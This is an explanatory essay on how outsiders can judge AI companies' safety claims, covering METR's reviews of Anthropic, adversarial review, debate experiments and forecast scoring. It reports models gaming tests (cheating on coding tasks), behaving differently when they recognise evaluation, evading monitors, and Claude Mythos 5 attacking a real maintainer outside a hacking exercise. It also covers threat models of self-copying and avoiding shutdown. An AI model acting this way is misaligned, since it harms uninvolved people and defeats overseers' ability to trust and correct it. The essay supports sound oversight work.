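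Much of METR's review still depended on Anthropic's word. METR asked the company to confirm ten assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that training had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning. METR could not publish the answers. To make a false answer riskier, it asked Anthropic to let employees read them. It also arranged to interview staff who had not seen the answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

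One of the ten answers was wrong. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error mattered because such pressure makes a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. METR did not accuse Anthropic of misleading it, and the company may simply not have known enough about its own training. If METR had accepted the first answer, it would have repeated the mistake in its review with an outsider's authority.

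METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, said that in Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, all five people whose answers had implied higher risk switched to negative ones after Anthropic followed up. METR was then relying on Anthropic's account of the results. By May, it had seen more material and reported that one of the five had never directly answered. Readers should therefore distinguish what a reviewer checked from what the company told the reviewer.

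For the review of 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR had only the internal version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. They could look for gaps in its reasoning but had no logs or other documents to check its facts against. They call the review "relatively lightweight". It did not draw on the employee-like access for METR staff that Anthropic had announced five days earlier, because the reviewers had started work under older terms.

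### What a veto does to a favourable review

| METR's review | Evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
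| 20 October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions; METR made minor edits after feedback |

The terms did not improve steadily, so a review's date isn't a reliable guide to its terms. In October 2025, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the text for confidential information but wouldn't be approving the conclusions. The March 2026 terms gave Anthropic an explicit right to block the whole review, though METR said it wanted to limit this right to redactions in future. METR dropped company approval for its Frontier Risk Report in May, but the review of 20 October was again subject to a veto. Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, it can redact METR's findings but not block them.

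A company's veto can matter even if it goes unused, because reviewers may soften a draft to avoid provoking it. The effect on readers depends on whether they know a review is under way. Suppose a competent reviewer agrees with a claim of low risk 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. A published agreement is then three times as likely if the claim is true, even if the company would have blocked a disagreement, provided readers know there was exactly one review. If the review never appeared, they could treat its absence as evidence against the claim.

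Now suppose the company secretly commissions five independent reviews and publishes one that agrees. If the claim is true, at least one reviewer will almost certainly agree. If it is false, the chance that at least one agrees is still 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The published agreement is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so readers learn almost nothing from it. During the March 2026 review, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was happening. That made the veto much less useful for hiding a bad result, because people would have noticed if the review had not come out.

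METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the Frontier Risk Report, which it called a meaningful improvement. But the terms were worse in another way, because any participant could leave silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether another company dropped out.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected the text. It set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. Cutting weak claims is normal editing, but METR doesn't describe a similar rule for flattering ones, so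 the report probably presents the companies a little more favorably than the evidence supports. A commenter on METR's post argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### Whether withheld material mattered

A reviewer who has seen the redacted passages can tell readers a good deal about them without revealing what they contain. In both October 2025 and March 2026, METR judged Anthropic's redactions on four points:

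- scope, meaning what kind of material Anthropic removed and how much
- justification, meaning whether the reasons Anthropic gave were good ones
- balance, meaning whether Anthropic's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing
- materiality, meaning whether the missing text affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

Outsiders most need to know whether the redacted information is material. In October 2025, METR found that the redactions were small and reasonable, and that only those comparing Anthropic's models with one another were material. Some of these redacted passages estimated how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. METR relied on these estimates when judging what Opus 4 could do but could not directly verify them, so readers had to trust both Anthropic's figures and METR's judgement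 of them.

In March 2026, METR examined five redactions. It thought that Anthropic had described one of them incompletely, and that some of the information in another could be published with little downside. None of the five had much influence on METR's conclusions. But the four tests apply only to text that Anthropic wrote into its report and then removed. Anthropic also privately gave METR information that was never in the report, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included it.

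Some of that private information would have interested readers, including two problems they know about only because METR put them in its review. Anthropic told METR that its scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of its training environments. Anthropic staff then did a basic check of those by hand. Anthropic also said that one test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of this than reported. That was reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

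The review of 20 October 2026 contains a more serious case. Anthropic did not redact the review, but it had withheld some examples from the public version of its own Risk Report. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could not share the examples, but they could say whether the examples made them more or less confident in the monitoring. A reader should look for a statement like that in any review of a redacted report. A statement that the redacted material did not change the reviewers' conclusion is much less informative, because the conclusion may be broad enough to hold even if that material contained a lot of bad news.

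### Whether the reviewer ever disagrees

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in five reviews since October 2025. An honest reviewer would have done the same if the risk was low each time, so this agreement doesn't show that METR is too friendly. METR's disagreements over particular claims are more informative, because a reviewer who only wanted to please the company would have kept most of them to itself.

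METR has disagreed on many such points. The published October 2025 review lists nine minor issues and three significant ones. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. Anthropic revised its report in response to some of these, so readers saw only the revised argument. The revisions probably improved the report, but they also made Anthropic's first attempt look stronger than it was.

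METR handled this differently in March 2026 by publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original report and its revised one. The second review drops two significant issues and six minor ones. METR recommends reading the first, which is also more useful to an outsider who wants to know how well a company reasons without help.

The March review contains two major objections. The first is that Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, so its good behaviour in them is weak evidence. METR pointed to misbehaviour that those tests had missed, such as cheating in more than 10% of runs on one internal set of long programming tasks. The second is that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

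METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Preliminary results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was switched off. Anthropic's August Risk Report later relied mostly on a very similar claim about covert capabilities.

METR still agreed in March that the risk was very low, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In October 2025, it had relied on experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were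 not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

All three agreements therefore depend heavily on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or on their not having caused one so far. That may well be a good reason to call the risk low, but it gets weaker with each new model. Public use also provides no evidence about an in-house model such as Model 2. METR thought Anthropic's models were still too weak to be very dangerous, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would show when that changed. A newspaper report in October that outside experts had found the models safe would have misstated this conclusion.

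Some evidence suggests that METR's criticism influences what Anthropic does. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, up from 10%. By August, Anthropic reported that one monitor covered all the relevant output from its most common agent tools, though it may have been planning this anyway. METR also recommended replacing the staff survey with more rigorous tests.

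### The case against METR

Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in AI companies. Soon afterwards, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (16 September 2026) that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority.

Gyges questions METR's independence, starting with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. Under its less strict conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict but doesn't remove it, and they have no good way to work out how much a friendship changed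 a report.

The financial argument is more mixed. METR does not accept funding from AI companies, or donations made by their employees or at their direction. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for engineering and research as well as evaluations. Gyges points out that tokens are the companies' main product, so METR is accepting something worth a lot of money. METR needs access to the models to test them, but that is a weaker reason for free use in its other work.

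Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the grantmaker expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR's rule on donations, as worded, covers employees of AI companies but not investors. METR lists more than a dozen sources of funding, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, but the list gives no amounts, so an outsider can't tell how much METR depends on any one funder.

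Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands. This is a good reason to doubt that METR could watch everything Anthropic does. The staffing gap matters less for a narrow question, since three people can find a flaw in an argument, as the review of 20 October showed. A reader should therefore trust METR more on the points it says it examined than on whether Anthropic has other problems that nobody looked for.

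The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Publicity gives METR some protection, because people would suspect retaliation if Anthropic removed METR's staff just after a critical report. But Anthropic could also answer questions more slowly or give METR less interesting material, and outsiders might never find out.

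Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, offers a partial defence without replying to Gyges directly. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Readers would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult questions. Overly friendly evaluators would also be easier to spot. Cotra thinks METR came close to this standard in its report on the attack on Hugging Face. The report explained METR's methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code.

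This defence works only when the company allows the evidence to be published. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on that question, which makes Gyges's points about independence matter more.

Readers should be more sceptical when METR agrees with Anthropic than when it criticises the company, because METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. METR risks losing that cooperation by calling Anthropic's report far from adequate, and would probably not do so without good reason. But it also has some incentive to criticise, because it exists to give early warning of dangerous AI and its donors presumably want it to look hard for problems.

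## Adversarial review: setting informed parties against each other

An outsider who cannot check METR's judgement can look for someone who knows as much as METR and has the opposite motive. Adversarial review means having a claim examined by someone whose task or interest is to prove it wrong. Courts rely on it to inform jurors, who know less about the case than either lawyer, because each lawyer has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out.

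### Why a less informed judge can decide well

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) works out when this succeeds. As an invented example, suppose a model completed 7 of 10 dangerous tasks in a test, and a regulator wants to know the score but hasn't seen the results. The company and a critic both have the results. The company wants the regulator's estimate to be low, and the critic wants it to be high. Either can prove a success or a failure by handing over the transcript of that task. Neither can forge a transcript, but both can withhold results they dislike. The regulator naively guesses the middle of whatever range the transcripts leave open.

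If only the company speaks, it shows the regulator the three failures. The score could then be anything from 0 to 7, so the regulator guesses 3.5. If only the critic speaks, the regulator sees the seven successes and guesses 8.5, midway between 7 and 10. If both speak, the regulator sees all ten transcripts and gets the right answer, 7. This happens because the critic gains by producing another success whenever the guess is below 7, and the company gains by producing another failure whenever it is above 7.

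This works even if neither side is fair-minded and the regulator knows nothing about the tasks. But for every wrong estimate, someone must stand to gain from correcting it and be able to prove the truth. The parties therefore need opposed interests, and the regulator must be able to verify the facts once someone has stated them. If the critic were another company that also wanted a low estimate, both would hand over the same three failures and the regulator would again estimate 3.5.

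Milgrom and Roberts find that a sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may do just as well with one interested party as with several competing ones. In the example, a shrewd regulator who saw only three failures would conclude there were no more, because the company would have shown them. To reason this way, the regulator must know what the company wants and that the company has the full results. In frontier AI, a company may want its model to look harmless or formidable, and outsiders often don't know which tests it ran. An opponent with access to the records is therefore especially valuable.

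The result applies to facts such as whether a model completed a task, but not to the judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely, which no document can verify. Opponents can still expose the facts behind that judgement, so outsiders have to take less on trust.

### Critics, rivals and sworn witnesses

A company can appoint its own critic. Anthropic asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team to review its 2025 pilot risk report, and published the team's review as well as METR's. Drug regulators seek outside criticism when they put a contested application to an advisory committee. An internal critic can see more than almost any outsider, but works for the people whose argument they are criticizing. An assigned critic may also be less useful than a sincere one. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more and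 better ideas in a group than one assigned to argue the other side. A company that wants a serious critic should probably pick someone who already doubts the conclusion.

Rival labs have a more natural motive to find each other's flaws. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as or better than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

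Each company published something unflattering about the other and also conceded its competitor's strengths, which makes the results more credible than self-assessment. But the exercise covered only models already on the market, and neither company got the other's training records, so neither could have tested most of the premises in a document like Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. A company also designs its tests around the faults it has seen in its own models, so those tests can make a rival's model look better or worse than it is.

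Questioning under oath can reach evidence that a company would never volunteer. Rep. Casar asked Anthropic good questions about its incident count, but a letter from one member of Congress doesn't compel an answer the way a subpoena does. An oath is weaker protection when the question is about opinion, because it is hard to prove what an executive believes. In 1994, the heads of seven US tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, including some from decades earlier in which their own staff called nicotine addictive. A lawyer questioning an AI company should therefore ask whether a particular monitor was running on a particular date, and demand the logs.

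Sworn questioning can also show where a witness's knowledge came from. In 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company about a memo accusing Sam Altman of dishonesty. He acknowledged that much of the memo's evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati. Someone who had only read the memo might have counted Sutskever and Murati as two independent sources.

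### Two analyses of the Mythos 5 test

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic provided an unusually good example of adversarial review on 23 October 2026, when both published analyses of the institute's July test of Claude Mythos 5. The model went out of bounds in nine runs, and in the worst of them it attacked a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise.

Both organisations had reputations to protect. The institute had left internet access on, and some of its instructions were faulty. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. Blaming the model would draw attention away from these mistakes. Anthropic would look better if the test environment was to blame, or if its newer models no longer had the problem.

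The institute also had the records because it had run the test, so Anthropic could not decide which transcripts the institute saw. Under the agreed terms, a few researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's researchers took the transcript from just before a key step in the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer. When asked directly, after about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task, it attacked in every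 sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) summarises Anthropic's own replays, in which Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time. When researchers inserted thoughts about harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning, the rate fell to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of cases, and in 5% when it received more evidence that the people were real.

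Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer Claude models much less so. Both also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it carry on.

This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be. The teams discussed their findings as they worked, and the institute ran its simulations on a version of Petri, a tool Anthropic developed, with Claude Opus 5 directing the scenarios. Still, Anthropic accepted a conclusion that was bad for it. Radar Digital reports that the company called the episode a particularly serious form of deception that it had not seen before in its internal evaluations or documented incidents.

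Anthropic and the institute differed on why the newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may have contributed. The institute would not attribute the improvement to training, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise that their alignment was being tested. These positions are compatible, since training may have contributed even if recognising the test accounted for most of the improvement. But a customer deciding whether to trust a newer model would want to know which contributed more.

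The institute's data come from 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a clearly stated target. The table shows the share of runs in which a model attempted the final stage of an attack on somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason in the models' reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Attempted the final stage | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
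| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but the reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if the job were easier. Astra's score is harder to interpret because in 89% of runs Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated.

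A rough calculation can test whether awareness explains the whole drop in attacks. If Opus 5 were no better than Mythos 5, except that it never attacked when it recognised an alignment test, it would have to recognise the test in more than 98% of runs to bring the attack rate down from Mythos 5's 60% to 1%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for its own alignment audits, based on the models' internal activity. Awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If the share had also been 32% in the institute's scenarios, Opus 5 should have attacked in about 41% of runs, and awareness alone would be a poor explanation. But those audits used different scenarios, and the institute's may have been much easier to recognise as tests, so the calculation doesn't settle the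 matter.

Anthropic could check the training explanation by suppressing the internal activity linked to recognising a test, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rerunning the institute's scenarios on the newer models. If attacks stayed rare, that would favour the explanation. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, even though the share of affected transcripts had risen to 43%.

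Both sets of experiments also support qualifying the claim that newer models behave better, because the improvement may be mostly in whether a model starts an attack and much less in whether it stops. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model started attacks in 0% to 13% of cases. But when the institute placed models in the middle of an attack, every model in that comparison except Opus 5.5 often carried on, including Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 did better partly because it recognised the test.

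The institute could not go further because it lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the models. Both organisations could check the transcripts, and they largely agreed about what was in them. Only Anthropic had the training records, and the disagreement about training remains open. The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which will help more with questions about the transcripts than with questions about training unless METR also gets the training records.

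Access to future models also depends on Anthropic. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute included the model in its October analysis, which was too late for any finding to affect the release decision.

### Experiments with non-expert judges

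In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so a person could supervise a more knowledgeable system. Researchers have since tested whether judges with less information do better when they hear both sides.

In an early test, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short written arguments for competing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, and the arguments didn't make them more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Experienced human debaters argued for two possible answers to a question about a long story. The judge could not read the story but saw quotations the debaters chose from it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single "consultant",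 who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a consultant, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges who heard a debate chose correctly 88% of the time, against 60% for people who answered without help or access to the story. With weaker language models as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which eases the worry that persuasive speakers will mislead people. The debaters' quotations could be checked against the story, so these experiments come close to meeting Milgrom and Roberts's conditions.

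Results are less consistent where those conditions don't hold. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a consultant who was equally likely to argue for either answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, but that comparison gave mixed results on mathematics, logic and other tasks without such a text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people with differing prior beliefs judge factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Their judgments were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser.

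In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Gabriel Recchia and colleagues told people that an AI model was usually but not always right, which is more realistic than a consultant who is wrong half the time. The methods they tested gave no overall advantage, although in one study, showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In another, people who researched the question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

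The choice of baseline matters for AI companies' claims too. If 90% of a company's statements are true, an outsider who believes all of them will be right more often than the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates, but will miss every false reassurance. When one missed danger could do far more harm than several false alarms, a method that catches some false reassurances can be worth using even if it lowers overall accuracy.

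### When both sides stay unconvinced

The story experiments had a correct answer to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something harder in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible collapse. The concerned group consisted of experts on AI or its risks. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments.

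After eight weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The researchers found little sign that participants had misunderstood or failed to engage with each other's arguments. Much of the disagreement was about the more distant future and how readily to accept a forecast of radical change. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that period at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

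Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one point, or 5%. METR's Frontier Risk Report went part of the way toward that conclusion by judging small rogue deployments plausible.

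One dramatic finding therefore probably won't settle the argument about catastrophe. But the exercise gave outsiders a useful list of observable events that both sides agreed were relevant before anyone knew the outcome. A journalist without access to any model can ask a company and its critics for such a list. If neither can name an event that would change its estimate, more evidence about the model is unlikely to resolve their dispute.

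### How adversarial review fails

Opponents may share an interest in the question under review. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, but both would suffer if lawmakers concluded that every frontier model was too dangerous to sell. Each has a motive to expose a fault found only in the other's models, and much less motive to publicise one they share. Adding Google and Meta would not fix this. The review needs someone who gains from exposing a fault common to all of them, such as an insurer who would have to pay for the damage or a lawyer for people the models have harmed. Such people may exaggerate, which is a reason to let the companies answer them.

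An argument can also be too long for the judge to check. If it has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who has time to examine five at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. A critic who knows where the mistake is can point to it. But sometimes neither side knows where it is, a problem Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 after running practice debates. The critic can then say only that there is probably an error somewhere, which a critic of a sound argument could also say. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) proposes a partial remedy, in which one AI system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other assigns each a probability. The paper proves that an honest system can win without far more computation than its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those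 probabilities.

For a document as long as Anthropic's August Risk Report, a judge could adapt this idea by asking the critic to name the premise most likely to be false, then asking both sides to argue only about that. That premise might well be the claim that Anthropic's models lack strong covert capabilities. This method leaves other errors undiscovered, but the judge doesn't need to find them if the premise is false and the conclusion depends on it.

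Adversarial review of frontier AI most often fails because the company has all the data, so a critic who suspects it of dropping an unfavourable test can't prove it. Courts can partly remedy this problem by letting a jury assume that evidence was unfavourable if a party destroyed or withheld it despite a duty to produce it. An outsider can reason similarly when a company refuses a narrow request for a record it clearly has, such as the number of runs behind a percentage. The inference is weaker when the company has a good reason for secrecy, such as protecting details that would help someone build a weapon. In that case, the outsider can ask the company to show the record to a critic it did not choose and let that critic publish a one-line answer to the disputed question.

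## Scoring predictions and what a track record is worth

Outsiders can check a prediction without a company's records once its date has passed. If a chief executive says in March that AI will soon write nearly all code, a journalist can find out in the autumn whether it does. Goldman thought such track records might be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. But a track record is weak evidence unless somebody wrote the predictions down properly and kept all of them.

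### Turning a statement into a forecast

A forecast that outsiders can score needs:

1. an event with a date
2. a probability
3. a rule, written in advance, for deciding whether the event happened
4. a place on a full list of the forecaster's predictions, including the misses

People argue most about the rule for deciding whether a prediction came true. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* marked this false "in the relevant sense" and rejected lines of code as a measure because a simple script can generate any number of them. Commenters then disagreed about whether Amodei had meant lines, economically useful code or code at Anthropic. The prediction probably failed on most of these readings, but anyone who chooses a definition after seeing the figures can choose one that gives the verdict they want.

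A written rule for grading predictions can still test the wrong thing. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) publishes a rule for each prediction it grades. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The site marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew. Although that is a fair test of his career advice, it is a poor way to judge whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans.

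Some forecasters get round the problem by letting a person decide the outcome. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The question will be easy to settle, but people answering it have to predict what Bostrom will say as well as how the technology will develop. Readers can also mistake the answers for direct forecasts about the technology. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised a report after an error of this kind.

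Full lists of past predictions and their outcomes are rare. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, is an exception. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the forecasts came without probabilities, and a 48% hit rate could be excellent for bold predictions or poor for safe ones. AI Forecast Ledger has settled only five predictions, four of them misses, and it deliberately collects the loudest ones. Its results can't show how good AI forecasters are in general, because people who make loud predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot to happen.

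### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

A survey by the website AI Digest provides a worked example. It asked people whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were during 2025. The table uses the median forecasts and outcomes in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

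| Risk area | Median forecast | Did OpenAI raise the rating? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Unknown | None |

The three settled forecasts have an average score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, before anyone could settle the fourth. A "no" would have improved the average to 0.23 and a "yes" would have worsened it to 0.28, so nobody can tell whether the four forecasts together would have scored better than forecasting 50% each time.

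Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If someone believes an event is 80% likely but reports a probability of q, their expected score is 0.8 × (1 − q)² + 0.2 × q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.8. The score does not adjust for difficulty, so a person who forecasts only sunrises will score better than one who forecasts elections. Outsiders should therefore compare people on the same questions or correct for how hard the questions were. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI forecasters that makes this correction.

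### How many forecasts it takes to tell two people apart

Suppose events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time. Anna always says 80% and Ben always says 60%. Anna's expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Ben's is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20. Anna is the better forecaster by 0.04 per question.

Luck can easily hide Anna's average lead of 0.04. She beats Ben by 0.12 when the event happens and loses by 0.28 when it doesn't. These results are 0.40 apart, so the standard deviation of the gap is 0.40 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16, four times the average lead. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.16/√n, so it takes 64 questions for a lead of 0.04 to equal two standard errors. Even then, Anna's measured lead would fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

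AI Digest's yearly survey had eleven questions. At that rate, 64 would take about six years. That estimate assumes the questions are independent, which they aren't, because one advance in training can raise scores in maths, programming and hacking all at once. If the gaps on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 64 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above ten. Banks can test their risk models against every day's trading, but AI forecasters have far less data.

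The forecasting site Metaculus has had the same problem with larger samples. It compares professional forecasters with AI bots, and the round covered in *FutureEval Spring Results* used 99 shared questions. In the summer round, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so a gap at least that large would be very common even if the two groups were equally good.

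### Who underestimated AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks. By 2025 it could settle 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three benchmark results, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

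These four results are probably closer to one surprise than four, because they all came from language models improving faster than people expected. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology, where progress was disappointing. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. A general tendency to expect slow change would explain the superforecasters' results on both AI and climate technology.

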